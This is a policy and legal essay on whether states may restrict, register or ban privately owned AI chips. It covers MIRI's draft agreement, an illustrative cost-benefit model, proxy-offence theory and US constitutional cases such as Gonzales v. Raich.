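The treaty's one condition on underground tests was that the testing state keep radioactive debris within its own borders, as described in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Other countries could measure stray debris without inspecting the test site. Even so, American and Soviet tests sometimes released radioactive gases that crossed borders, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013).

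A rule on AI could regulate an effect that outsiders can see, such as the release of a model, instead of private training. EU law already works roughly this way, because most of its AI duties begin when a company supplies a model to others. Such a rule would not apply to an owner who trained a dangerous model and used it in secret.

The National Security Archive judges that the 1963 exemption for underground tests helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making such tests routine. The two governments did not agree to limit these tests to 150 kilotons until 1974.

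Exempting small clusters would probably weaken a rule less at first than exempting underground tests weakened the nuclear test ban. An underground test could advance a weapons programme much as an atmospheric one did, whereas 16 H100s are far less useful for building a frontier model than 100,000. But the gap between small and large clusters shrinks as training methods improve, and an exemption would give researchers a reason to improve the methods that work on small clusters.

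### Switching off chips that cannot be verified

Article VII(3) of MIRI's draft agreement takes the opposite approach to the 1963 treaty by requiring an operator to switch off a set of chips if the agreement's technical body decides that its methods can't give enough assurance about what the chips are doing. Inspectors, or another approved method, must then keep confirming that the chips stay off. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the same rule as requiring a facility to shut down if its chips can't be verified.

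Scher and colleagues see two ways to prevent large-scale training. States could make sure nobody has the chips, or they could monitor the chips that exist. They prefer monitoring because it would let people keep using existing AI models, and because access to chips would give countries a reason to take part. But they think current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. Until better hardware exists, they expect the choice to be between continuous on-site inspection and switching the chips off.

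The technical body could also try milder restrictions under Article VII(4). With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so limiting a data centre to slow cables could let it run models but not train them. The body could also limit the chips' speed or the precision of their arithmetic.

Confirming that a known chip is off is much easier than working out what a running chip is computing. A meter on its power cable would show almost no current, and inspectors could put a tamper-evident seal on the server. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities.

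The main difficulty with Article VII(3) is that the draft does not define sufficient assurance. No AI chip yet has certified, tamper-resistant monitoring, so a strict technical body could order almost every facility without resident inspectors to shut down. An honest operator could do little to prevent this, because better evidence would depend on technology that others must develop. The body would have to lead that research, but any delay would harm the operators.

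Scher and colleagues also consider the opposite objection, that the rule is too lenient. A country that left the agreement could switch its chips back on. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept a shorter warning time in exchange for continued use of existing models.

None of this applies to the visual-effects firm, because MIRI's draft lets chips below the 16-H100 line stay outside monitored facilities. Only operators above that line must stop if they can't demonstrate compliance. Owners below it may continue without demonstrating anything, much as governments could keep testing nuclear weapons underground after the 1963 test ban. If a state lowered the line to include the firm, Article VII(3) would amount to a ban, since a company with six employees could not pay for continuous inspection.

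### Why the draft also restricts research

Article VIII applies to people regardless of what hardware they own. It restricts research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. MIRI's examples include distributed training, more efficient AI chips and new ways of manufacturing them, and training methods that would greatly increase a general model's abilities or reduce the compute it needs. The technical body could place some of this research under supervision and ban the rest. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would remain unrestricted.

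An earlier version, Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It*, was broader. It also covered training methods designed for consumer hardware and any research into forms of AI other than machine learning. It restricted every improvement in the efficiency of frontier methods, while the later text restricts only those that dramatically reduce compute.

The first argument for Article VIII is that the compute needed for a given result keeps falling, which would force regulators to monitor ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues add that progress can come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery might give regulators little warning. A new approach to AI might also need far less compute than current methods, so limits on chips would achieve little.

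Distributed training is on the list because it would let people use many small, scattered clusters to train a dangerous model. It also weakens the restrictions in Article VII(4), because distributed runs such as Covenant-72B exchange so little data that slow cables would not stop them. A cluster with more efficient chips would be easier to hide because it would use less electricity.

But research is even harder to detect than small clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that the top conferences attract about 70,000 people. Millions more have basic knowledge of the field. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Domestic efforts could begin with publication and funding, on the assumption that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their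 jobs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary hardware might go undetected.

Unmonitored small clusters are a weak point in the draft as a whole. MIRI considers small clusters tolerable only if research stops, but a single chip is enough for useful research, such as Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of network designs. An authority that doesn't monitor them has to enforce the research ban almost entirely by watching people.

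A ban also couldn't withdraw methods that researchers have already published, such as DiLoCo. It could slow further improvements, but also AI safety research, which uses many of the same techniques.

Another objection is that Article VIII would give governments dangerous powers over scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent system. They propose narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. However, they compare the agreement with an unrestrained race and say little about whether milder rules would reduce the danger while giving governments fewer powers.

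Researchers could also move to countries outside the agreement. MIRI answers that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could still detect and deter dangerous projects elsewhere. That control would be much less useful against a method that needed only 16 chips.

### A simple model of the choice

The choice between permission, checks and a ban depends on how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do. The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. It considers one owner over one year:

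- p is the probability that the owner uses the hardware for something prohibited.
- H is the harm that results if nobody stops it.
- V is the value of the owner's lawful use.
- d is the probability that checks detect prohibited use in time to prevent the harm.
- c is the cost of the checks.

The expected value of each policy is then:

Permission = (1 − p)V − pH

Checks = (1 − p)V − p(1 − d)H − c

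Fully obeyed ban = 0

Checks are better than permission when the harm they are expected to prevent, pdH, is greater than their cost. A fully obeyed ban is better than permission when the harm it is expected to prevent, pH, is greater than the value it is expected to lose, (1 − p)V.

Suppose that one owner in 1,000 would misuse the hardware, lawful use is worth $50,000 a year, and checks cost $10,000 and catch half of all misuse. The two columns differ only in how much harm misuse would cause.

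| Policy | Harm of $10 million | Harm of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | $39,950 | −$950,050 |
| Checks | $34,950 | −$460,050 |
| Fully obeyed ban | $0 | $0 |

Permission is the best policy and the ban is the worst if the harm is $10 million, but the order reverses if it is $1 billion. In that case, checks could match the ban only if they caught about 96 per cent of misuse.

The ban is better than permission once the harm exceeds about $50 million. If only one owner in 100,000 would misuse the hardware, the threshold rises to about $5 billion. Nobody has measured the share of private owners who would train a dangerous model, so people can reasonably disagree about it by a factor of 100 and reach opposite conclusions from the same formula.

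Inspectors' wages are only one drawback of checks. The War on the Rocks article argues that each additional check may expose valuable information, and that better analysis of the data improves detection but also reveals more secrets. The article is about rival states, but a small firm has secrets too, including its clients' unreleased footage.

### From detecting use to detecting possession

The value in the last row is zero on the assumption that everyone obeys. In practice, honest owners would give up their hardware while some dishonest ones kept it. If q is the probability that the ban stops an owner who would misuse the hardware, the ban's value is −p(1 − q)H, before subtracting the cost of enforcement.

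A ban changes what the authority has to prove. Under a system of checks, it must find the hardware and then recognise the prohibited use. Under a ban, it only has to find the hardware. If f is the chance of finding the hardware and k is the chance of recognising the use once inspectors have found it, then

d = f × k

q = f

A ban can therefore add at most f(1 − k), assuming the authority searches equally hard in both cases. The next table gives two invented examples.

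| Hardware | Chance of finding it (f) | Chance of recognising misuse (k) | Misuse stopped by checks | Misuse stopped by a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered rack, well-disguised training | 99% | 50% | 49.5% | 99% |
| Undeclared rack bought second-hand | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 5% |

A ban doubles the share of misuse that the authority stops when the rack is registered, but raises it by only half a percentage point when the rack is undeclared. If misuse would cause $1 billion of harm, that half-point is worth $5,000 per owner, far less than the $50,000 of lawful use that the ban would destroy. A ban therefore helps only where possession is easier to detect than use, and small private racks are hard to find.

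A ban could also make hardware harder to find. Someone planning to misuse a server might register it if the checks seemed easy to fool, but would have no reason to if the authority would then take it away. If f fell from 99 to 5 per cent as a result, the ban would stop far less misuse than the checks had.

Compulsory registration would offer much of the same advantage as a ban while letting honest owners keep their racks. An inspector who found an undeclared rack would not have to work out what it was computing, because owning it without registering would already be an offence. Registration would catch the same 5 per cent of undeclared racks as a ban. The ban's extra benefit would come mainly from stopping owners who would otherwise register their hardware and then misuse it.

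In some circumstances, a ban would make possession easier to detect. Dealers could refuse every private buyer without judging anyone's purpose, and an employee who saw a rack in the office would know it was illegal. This works best for specialised hardware that few people own. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so 16 H100s match about 48 to 160 ordinary machines. Many offices have that many ordinary computers, and an inspector would learn almost nothing from finding them.

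The War on the Rocks article describes a similar pattern in arms control, noticed by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biological equipment. Silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from other structures. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may stand in an ordinary factory. A large AI data centre has some features of both. The firm's server is closer to the fermenter, because it belongs to a legitimate business and no one can tell how it is used by looking at it.

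### Free training and investment in resilience

If an authority can't find most small clusters, it may do better to leave their owners alone and spend the money on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, hospitals could secure their networks, and governments could prepare to produce vaccines faster. These defences would work against a dangerous model whether someone trained it on a hidden cluster, downloaded it or stole it from a large company. They would also work against attackers in countries that have not joined an agreement.

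Fist and colleagues include resilience among their seven areas for action. They write mainly about automated AI research at frontier companies, but three of their criteria for sound policy also count against restricting small clusters. A measure should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never materialise. It should not create a regulatory apparatus that officials or companies are likely to misuse. A national search for private servers would do badly on all three. Resilience measures such as making a hospital network more secure would be useful even if those risks never materialised.

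In the model, resilience reduces the harm H for every owner, whether or not the authority knows who they are. If it halved a harm of $10 million, and one owner in 1,000 misused their compute each year, it would be worth $5,000 per owner, or $50 million a year for 10,000 owners.

The same arithmetic favours permission much less when the harm is larger. For a harm of $1 billion, resilience would have to prevent about 95 per cent of it for permission to do as well as a fully obeyed ban. Few defences are that effective, though the comparison assumes full compliance, which few bans achieve.

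Scher and colleagues call defensive technology a noble aim but doubt that it would be enough. They note that some technologies favour the attacker and suggest that biological weapons may be one. Even where defence eventually wins, AI may be able to attack computer networks before anyone has used it to secure them. They also expect superintelligence to enable new kinds of weapon that nobody has prepared for. Resilience depends on surviving a disaster and learning from it, which would be impossible if an AI system permanently took control or killed everyone. The model's averages are also a poor guide in that case, because no number of good years could make up for the loss.

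This reply is persuasive if the harm is irreversible, but it supports limits on large training runs much more directly than restrictions on the firm's server. Even on MIRI's view, leaving small clusters alone adds little risk as long as the research ban holds. If the ban fails, ordinary computers will eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and a limit on specialised chips will no longer prevent it. Resilience would then be one of the few protections left, and even people who had always thought it inadequate would have to rely on it.

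## Whether harmless use may be forbidden because harmful use is hard to detect

A ban on private AI chips would mostly affect people who would never have trained a dangerous model. Whether that is acceptable depends only partly on whether the ban's benefits outweigh its burdens, because a criminal conviction also declares that someone has done wrong. Legal philosophers have debated this problem about crowbars, cash and guns, and much of their argument applies to chips.

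### Offences that stand in for other offences

Burglary is hard to prove unless a witness sees it or the police find the stolen goods. A bag with a crowbar and lock picks is much easier to find, so many legislatures have made it a crime to possess burglary tools. Some statutes list the tools, while others cover anything commonly used for burglary, and New York's wording allowed courts to convict people for having a screwdriver. Virginia requires proof that the owner intended to commit a burglary, but some other laws have required only that the owner knew about the tools. Bystranowski and Mungan point out in *Proxy Crimes* (2021) that having the tools is harmless in itself under every version, and that the state punishes it only to catch and deter burglars.

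Scholars call such a ban a proxy offence or proxy crime, though they define the term differently. Michael Moore, who probably introduced it, describes using a morally innocent act to stand in for a wrongful act or state of mind. Douglas Husak calls an offence a proxy if its purpose is something other than preventing the conduct it names. Bystranowski and Mungan require that the conduct be harmless in itself and that society have no reason to discourage it except to reduce the harm from some other activity.

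The last definition excludes drink-driving, because drunk drivers are dangerous on average even if they do nothing else wrong. A crowbar, by contrast, harms nobody until someone chooses to break in with it. A rack of H100s is like the crowbar, since it does no harm unless its owner trains a dangerous model and someone then misuses the model or loses control of it.

A legislature can create a proxy offence in two ways. It can drop an element of a harmful offence that prosecutors struggle to prove, as it does when it forbids officials to accept gifts because it is hard to prove that a gift bought a favour. It can also forbid different conduct that tends to accompany the harm, such as carrying burglary tools. A ban on all private training would be of the first kind, because it takes the offence of privately training a dangerous model and drops the requirement that the model be dangerous. A ban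 on owning the chips would be of the second kind.

Proxy offences can help the state by making convictions easier and letting the police step in before the harm occurs. They can also make the main crime harder to commit or less rewarding. For example, a burglar who leaves his tools at home will find it harder to break in.

Jeremy Bentham described the idea long before it had its current name, calling such crimes "presumed offences". His example was an English law that made it a felony for a mother to conceal the birth of an illegitimate child. Legislators took the concealment as a sign that she had killed the child or meant to. Bentham thought that courts should treat such conduct as evidence of the main crime, and that Parliament had created separate offences because it feared juries would be too lenient.

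### The case against

Moore's objection is a dilemma. If finding the tools makes it practically certain that their owner is a burglar, prosecutors can charge the owner with burglary and don't need a separate offence of possessing them. If it leaves real doubt, the possession offence allows the state to punish someone whose guilt it can't prove.

*Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent* (Bystranowski, 2017) examines what that risk means for retributivists, who hold that punishment is justified only if the offender deserves it. Many of them accept that a state may let some guilty people go but insist that it must never knowingly risk punishing an innocent person, so they want proof beyond reasonable doubt. They know that any court system makes mistakes, but they think a judge who convicts without being sure wrongs the particular defendant.

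A proxy offence seems to respect the criminal standard of proof, since the prosecutor must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had the tools. Some scholars accept this answer because they think the presumption of innocence applies only to trials. Others think it also binds legislatures, which may criminalise conduct only if they are sure, beyond reasonable doubt, that people who engage in it deserve punishment. Otherwise, they argue, a legislature could get around any standard of proof by rewriting the offence. Bystranowski finds this second reading more consistent with retributivism, but he takes no position on whether retributivism is right.

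Suppose the visual-effects firm buys a second server and now owns 16 H100s, which it still uses only to render video. It has not broken a law against training dangerous models, but if the law forbids owning 16 H100s, a prosecutor can prove the offence by counting the chips.

Even if a legislature needs a wide rule, it doesn't follow that everyone who breaks it must be punished. A common defence of wide rules is that the only alternative is a narrow rule that lets dangerous people escape. In *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, a review of a book by Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, Ferzan (2013) replies that a lower standard of proof would also catch more guilty people, and that this hardly justifies punishing the innocent. A court may still be able to identify the harmless defendant later and let them go, even if nobody can draft a narrower statute.

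Ferzan and her co-author Larry Alexander also object to punishing people for what they may do later. Someone who owns a crowbar can still decide not to use it, so a conviction at that stage rests on a prediction. She would let the state stop a person who intends a crime and has begun to act on that intention, because that person can't reasonably complain when others take the intention seriously. On this argument, the police could switch off the server of a group that had begun preparing a forbidden training run, but they would have no such ground for acting against the visual-effects firm, which has no harmful plan.

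### The case for

Consequentialists, who judge a rule by its results, do not object in principle to a lower effective standard of proof. They weigh the harm a rule prevents against the harmless activity it discourages, and expect the balance to differ between offences. The case for such a rule is strongest where evidence of the main crime is very hard to obtain. Britain, Australia and Denmark, for example, have made it an offence to travel without a legitimate purpose to areas held by terrorist groups, because their courts can seldom establish what a traveller did there.

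A lower standard of proof can even reduce the number of innocent people convicted, a result Bystranowski takes from a model by the legal economist Louis Kaplow. To use invented figures, suppose that under a high standard 1,000 harmless people keep their chips and courts wrongly convict 2 per cent of them, or 20 people. Under a lower standard, 700 of them give up their chips for fear of conviction, and courts convict 5 per cent of the remaining 300, or 15 people. Five fewer people are wrongly convicted, but 700 have lost something harmless.

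Proxy offences can also be clearer than the offences they support. Bystranowski compares a law against possessing more than 28 grams of cocaine with one that lets a court infer drug dealing from a "large quantity". Someone who uses cocaine but doesn't sell it can stay below the first limit but can only guess at the second. Similarly, an owner of AI chips could easily tell whether they were within a 16-chip limit, but would have to guess whether a law against training "dangerous" models covered theirs, since even specialists disagree about which models are dangerous.

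The penalty for a proxy offence is also usually lighter than for the main crime, which consequentialists see as a sensible adjustment to weaker evidence. Retributivists are unlikely to be satisfied, because giving half the normal sentence to a defendant who is 50 per cent likely to be guilty is too lenient if the defendant is guilty and too harsh if not.

Duff and Marshall (2015) think, in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, that much of the disagreement comes from treating two principles as one. The first gives the state a reason to criminalise conduct that wrongfully causes harm or a danger of harm. The second gives it a reason to criminalise even harmless conduct if doing so would efficiently prevent harm. Their example is an unlicensed gun owner who knows she is as careful as any licensed owner. She endangers nobody, so the first principle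 gives no reason to punish her. The second might give one if the licensing system prevents shootings and works only when everyone takes part.

Their argument also helps explain why a state might write detailed rules about objects. People arguably have some duty not to make it easy for others to cause harm, as someone does by leaving a gun in a car. But nobody could say exactly what "reasonable care" requires, so a prudent legislature specifies who may own a gun and how to store it. An owner of AI chips can create a similar risk by letting strangers use a server without asking what they want it for.

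Duff and Marshall discuss harms that build up from many small contributions. One household's rubbish in a river makes little difference, but everyone's together may threaten public health. Training split between many small sites has the same structure, so a rule that applied only to owners who had individually done something dangerous would not cover any of them.

Citizens may owe the state some things, such as truthful reports of their income, even when one person's failure to provide them harms nobody. If so, someone who knowingly ignores such a duty may deserve blame. Ferzan considers the related possibility that a person who defies a justified rule wrongly undermines the rule of law, but she doubts whether this should be a crime. How far the duty extends depends on what a state may fairly demand of its citizens, and opponents of proxy offences need a theory of that before they can reject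 all of them. Supporters need one too, because otherwise their view would let a legislature turn any harmless act into a wrong by forbidding it.

### What people think a proxy offence punishes

A court that convicts someone of owning unregistered chips may be punishing the missing registration, or it may be punishing training that it suspects but can't prove. Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki studied a similar question in *Uncertainty and Condemnation* (2024), with 426 Polish speakers, 208 of whom were law students or graduates. Each participant read one case about bribery and one about attempted homicide, decided whether to convict, and chose a prison sentence if they did. The proxy charges, which stand in for a crime that is harder to prove, were failing to make a required disclosure in the bribery case and illegally possessing a gun in the homicide case.

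The researchers varied the charge and the evidence. They kept the prosecutor's requested sentence and the maximum sentence the same for each case, so that participants wouldn't convict more readily just because less was at stake.

| Evidence of the main crime | Charge | Estimated conviction rate | Average sentence if convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious but inconclusive | Main crime | 27% | 37 months |
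| Suspicious but inconclusive | Proxy offence | 90% | 29 months |
| None | Proxy offence | 85% | 17 months |

Changing only the charge more than tripled the conviction rate, so the proxy offences made convictions easier, as legislatures intend. Removing the suspicion cut the average sentence for the same offence by 11 months, so participants seem to have punished people partly for an unproven crime.

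Removing the suspicion lowered the conviction rate by a small but statistically significant amount among participants with legal training, but made no clear difference among the others. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that lay people tend to take the charge at face value, while experts are more likely to see it as a way to get at the suspected crime. This gap worries them because the offender and the public are supposed to learn from a conviction what the offender did wrong. They recruited volunteers through social media, so the exact percentages may not hold for Poles in general, still less for other countries.

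In the last row, participants convicted in 85 per cent of the cases with no sign of the main crime. An owner of AI chips who innocently broke a hardware rule might therefore get a shorter sentence, but probably not an acquittal.

### Raising the penalty instead

A state could leave harmless conduct alone and punish the harmful kind more severely. As with spot checks on declared work, breaking the law doesn't pay if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Bystranowski breaks the expected penalty into three factors:

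E = S × a × b

S is the penalty, a is the chance that the authorities charge the offender, and b is the chance that a court convicts someone it tries. A high enough S can make up for a low chance of punishment.

Suppose a firm would gain $60,000 from a forbidden training run. It has a 5 per cent chance of being charged and, because training is hard to prove, a 60 per cent chance of being convicted if charged. The combined chance is 3 per cent, so a fine of $2 million gives an expected penalty of $60,000, equal to the gain. Making it an offence to own the hardware might raise the chance of conviction to 95 per cent, and a fine of about $1.26 million would then be enough. In this example, the state can achieve the same deterrence without forbidding anything harmless by making the fine for misuse about 60 per cent higher.

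The method has limits even when offenders can pay. If juries demand stronger evidence when the penalty is heavier, as some researchers think, raising S would lower b. A very high fine also does more damage when a court convicts the wrong person, and retributivists object to any penalty greater than the offender deserves.

#### Offenders who cannot pay

A firm with assets of $500,000 can lose no more than that, even if the fine is $2 million. With a 3 per cent chance of punishment, its expected penalty is only $15,000, a quarter of what it hopes to gain. A higher fine would not change this, so to deter the firm with fines alone, the state would have to raise the chance of punishment to 12 per cent.

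The proxy offence doesn't solve this problem either. If 95 per cent of those charged are convicted, the expected penalty rises to about $24,000, still far below the gain. Even if all of them were convicted, it would reach only $25,000, because 19 in 20 offenders are never charged. Making an offence easier to prove doesn't help investigators find hidden servers.

Prison can deter people who have no more money to lose. If the firm's owner would give up $200,000 to avoid a year in prison, the state would have to take all the firm's assets and imprison the owner for seven and a half years to cancel the $60,000 gain. Only one offender in 33 would serve that sentence, and it would be expensive for the state and hard to defend as proportionate if the training run had harmed nobody.

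#### Harm that no penalty can undo

Deterrence can succeed by ordinary standards and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose 100 owners are tempted to train a dangerous model and the threat of punishment stops 95 of them. That would be an extraordinary success against car theft. But if each of the other five has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is $50 million, while the expected fines from five firms with $500,000 each come to $75,000. No fine could make up for many deaths, and if an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to punish the owner.

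The threat of punishment also deters only people who think it applies to them. An owner who wrongly believes a model is safe won't expect to commit an offence by training it. Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe and doesn't expect to survive it has little reason to fear prison.

The best argument for acting before the harm is that an inspector who finds an illegal cluster can have it switched off, whatever its owner believes or can afford. According to Bystranowski and Mungan, a proxy offence that deters nobody can still be justified if the harm it prevents outweighs the fixed costs of enforcement. But prevention works only if the authority finds the cluster before the harm is done.

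### Bans, registers, licences and civil penalties

Most objections to proxy offences concern criminal punishment for harmless conduct. A state that wants to control chips can choose lighter penalties or narrower prohibitions.

These objections apply most strongly to a criminal ban on possession, because it takes hardware from harmless owners and condemns those who keep it. People who are convicted can also lose their jobs and reputations, so an error harms them more than the sentence alone would.

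A duty to register lets owners keep their chips and use them as before. Bystranowski and Mungan discuss a close parallel, the American duty to declare more than $10,000 in cash when crossing the border. Many honest people carry such sums, and the law only requires them to fill in a form. Bystranowski and Mungan still class failure to declare as a proxy offence, because the state punishes it as a sign of money laundering or other crime. The size of the penalty therefore matters. When one traveller hid more than $350,000 in a suitcase, the US Supreme Court refused to let the government keep all of it.

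A licence falls between the two, because the owner needs permission, which the authority can refuse. Licensing can be fairer than a ban if officials can tell careful applicants from careless ones. Officials who license guns can check applicants' criminal records and how they store their guns. Officials who license AI chips could check an applicant's identity and security, but would learn little about what the applicant might train next year. If they refuse anyone they are unsure about, licensing in effect bans small firms that can't afford to reassure them.

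A state can impose a civil penalty for breaking any of these rules. The offender pays but doesn't become a criminal, which answers part of the retributivist objection. Ferzan reports that Simester and von Hirsch think people have a moral right not to be falsely censured as criminals, and a modest civil fine involves much less censure. But a civil penalty can still be severe. A fine of $500,000 would close the visual-effects firm.

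### Four tests for a hardware rule

The literature suggests four tests of whether a state may forbid something harmless in order to prevent something harmful. The first is how often people who break the rule cause the harm. Duff and Marshall mention a strict version, which Husak discusses, that requires more than half of those who break the rule to cause harm or an unjustified risk. The second is how many harmless people the rule affects and how much they lose. The third is whether a narrower rule would be enough. The fourth is how serious and how likely the harm is.

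The table applies these tests to three possible rules.

| Test | Register 16 or more H100s | Ban unregistered clusters of that size | Ban training on any private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between breach and harm | Weak, but stronger if registering is easy | Weak, and weaker still if private owners can't register | Almost none |
| Loss to harmless people | Some time and privacy | Little if anyone can register, otherwise the hardware | All private training, including study and research |
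| Narrower rule available | A higher threshold, which would miss more clusters | Late registration, or a defence for harmless owners | A limit on compute or hardware |
| Harm at stake | Possibly very grave, but unlikely for any one cluster | The same | Possibly very grave, but most machines are too weak at present |

#### Registering 16 or more H100s

The first test depends on the share of rule-breakers who are dangerous, which may differ greatly from the share among all owners. If one of 1,000 owners plans misuse and never registers, and 5 per cent of the others also fail to register, about 51 owners break the rule and 2 per cent of them are dangerous. If registering is so quick that only 1 per cent of the others fail to do it, about 11 owners break the rule and the dangerous share rises to 9 per cent. Simple registration therefore makes a breach stronger evidence of danger, and it also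 burdens honest owners less.

Even 9 per cent is far short of half, so the rule fails Husak's strict version. That is a much stronger objection to prison for a first failure to register than to the duty itself. A small civil fine, with time to correct the mistake, would affect harmless owners so little that a weak link to harmful use may be acceptable. The state could reserve criminal charges for owners who had received a warning or lied on the form, since they would have done something wrong apart from owning chips.

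Registration does best on the second and third tests. The visual-effects firm would not have to declare its hardware until it bought a second server, and it could go on rendering. A duty that applied only to owners who planned to train dangerous models would be useless, because those owners would not register. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, especially if thieves or competitors obtained the list.

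#### Banning unregistered clusters

The effect of the second rule depends on who may register. If any owner may, it is the first rule with a heavier penalty, and the main question is whether that penalty is proportionate. If the authority registers only monitored facilities, as MIRI's draft would in effect require for clusters above 16 H100s, private owners lose the right to keep such clusters on their own premises. Some harmless owners would probably hide their chips rather than give them up. If 20 per cent of them did, only about one offender in 200 would be dangerous.

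Simester and von Hirsch's test for people who supply tools to others depends on the tool's core function. A military flamethrower has no ordinary lawful use, so a state may treat supplying one as taking part in the harm. A car has many lawful uses. In borderline cases, they would require proof that the supplier intended a crime. An H100 is much closer to the car, so this reasoning supports punishing dealers who knowingly equip a forbidden project, but not those who sell a server to a film studio.

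A defence for harmless owners would narrow the ban. Bystranowski and Mungan propose letting people charged with a proxy offence escape conviction by showing that they had no part in the harm it targets. The prosecutor still would not have to prove the hardest element, and the defendant, who has the best access to the evidence, would have to produce it. The visual-effects firm could show its invoices, finished videos and server logs.

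The usefulness of this defence would depend on the standard of proof. The firm could probably show that it was more likely than not that it had only rendered video. It could hardly prove beyond reasonable doubt that the server had never trained anything, because even measurements of a chip's energy use cannot rule out hidden work. But a group that trained at night and rendered by day would also have invoices and videos, so if the standard were low enough for the firm to meet, some guilty owners would meet it too.

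If a possible harm is grave enough, it can justify a ban even when few of the people restricted would cause it. If 16 H100s could be used to produce a weapon capable of killing millions, a state might reasonably forbid private clusters even though nearly all their owners were harmless, as it forbids private stocks of nerve agents. But MIRI thinks such a cluster probably poses minimal risk while research into better methods is on hold. If that is right, the present risk supports a register more clearly than a ban. The case for a ban would be stronger if 16 chips became enough to train a dangerous model.

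#### Banning training on any private machine

The third rule does badly on the first three tests. It would apply to a student training a tiny network on a laptop and to a researcher comparing designs on one chip. The visual-effects firm would break it by adjusting a downloaded model to remove scratches from old film. Hardly any of these people would be doing anything dangerous, and a limit on training compute or cluster size would exempt most of them.

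It also lacks a proxy offence's usual advantage of being easy to prove. Dropping the word "dangerous" from the offence removes one difficult element, but the authority would still have to prove what each machine had computed.

A supporter could answer that the harm is so grave that even a tiny reduction in risk justifies the prohibition. Simester and von Hirsch count the gravity and likelihood of harm in favour of a prohibition, but they weigh these against the value of the conduct and the loss of liberty. They also treat rights such as privacy and free expression as limits that a prohibition should not cross. Without such limits, anyone who assumed a large enough disaster could justify any prohibition, however unlikely the disaster was. Enforcing this prohibition would mean watching what people do on their own computers, and people could evade it by working offline.

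## Legal limits on restricting and searching private compute

To control private AI chips, a government needs the power to forbid people from owning or using them and the power to search for them. Courts apply different rules to each power. Even if Congress could ban a cluster in someone's garage, federal agents might still need a warrant to scan the garage for heat.

No court has ruled on a ban on private AI chips or a search for them. The closest cases concern things like cannabis plants, home distilleries, motorcycle trailers and electricity meters, so any conclusion about AI hardware has to be inferred from them.

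### How far Congress can reach into a home

The US Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. A federal limit on private chips would probably rest on its power to regulate commerce between the states. The leading case on how far that power extends into a home is *Gonzales v. Raich*. Angel Raich and Diane Monson grew cannabis for medical use, as California law allowed. According to Justia's *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), federal drug agents raided Monson's home and destroyed her six plants. The women argued that plants grown and used in one state were not interstate commerce, but they lost 6–3.

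In *Gonzales v. Raich*, the US Supreme Court majority relied on *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), about a farmer who grew more wheat than his quota allowed and used it on his own farm. The wheat of all such farmers together might affect the national market, even if one farmer's wheat hardly does. In *Raich*, the Court asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking that home-grown cannabis affected the national market, not whether it actually did. The Court found a rational basis partly because police would struggle to distinguish home-grown cannabis from traded cannabis, and because some of the home-grown crop might be sold illegally.

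Much of this seems to apply to home computing. Someone who trains a model on their own server doesn't rent chips from a cloud company, just as the farmer who grew his own wheat didn't buy any. A trained model is also easier to divert than a plant, since its owner can copy it and send it to another state in minutes.

In *Raich*, however, federal law prohibited both home-grown and traded cannabis, so agents didn't have to separate harmful plants from harmless ones. They only had trouble telling where a plant came from, which affected Congress's jurisdiction but not anyone's guilt. With AI chips, the difficulty is telling guilty owners from innocent ones. *Raich* therefore supports Congress's power to include private servers in a national scheme, but it doesn't establish that a ban would respect their owners' rights.

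It also matters whether a ban is part of a broader law. *Raich* upheld the ban on growing marijuana at home as part of a law that regulated a whole market. An isolated offence of training a model at home would look more like the offence in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), where the Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because it had nothing to do with economic activity. Congress then limited the ban to guns that had moved in interstate commerce, which covers nearly all guns. It could similarly limit a training offence to AI chips that had moved in interstate or foreign commerce, which would cover most of them because they come from Taiwan.

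Justice Thomas dissented in *Gonzales v. Raich* because he read the commerce power as covering the buying and selling of goods and services across state lines. On his view, Congress could probably regulate the sale of a server but not what its owner later computed on it at home. Four Massachusetts cannabis businesses asked the Court to overrule *Raich*. Canna Provisions (2025) argued that 38 states now had cannabis programmes and that interstate trade in the drug had fallen. In December 2025 the Court declined to hear the case (JURIST, *US Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to federal marijuana laws*, 2025), so *Raich* still binds the lower courts.

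Even if Congress clearly had the power to regulate private compute, it could not order states to carry out its rules. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't order local police to run background checks on gun buyers. By the same reasoning, the federal government would have to run a chip register itself or persuade states to help.

#### Home distilling and the argument from concealment

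A dispute over home distilling is closer to the problem of hidden hardware. An 1868 law forbids distilling in a dwelling or in a connected shed or yard, even by someone willing to pay the tax. National Law Review's *5th Circuit Affirms Ruling Home Distillation Ban Unconstitutional* explains that the government defended the law by arguing that people could evade the tax by hiding a still at home, where inspectors were least likely to find it.

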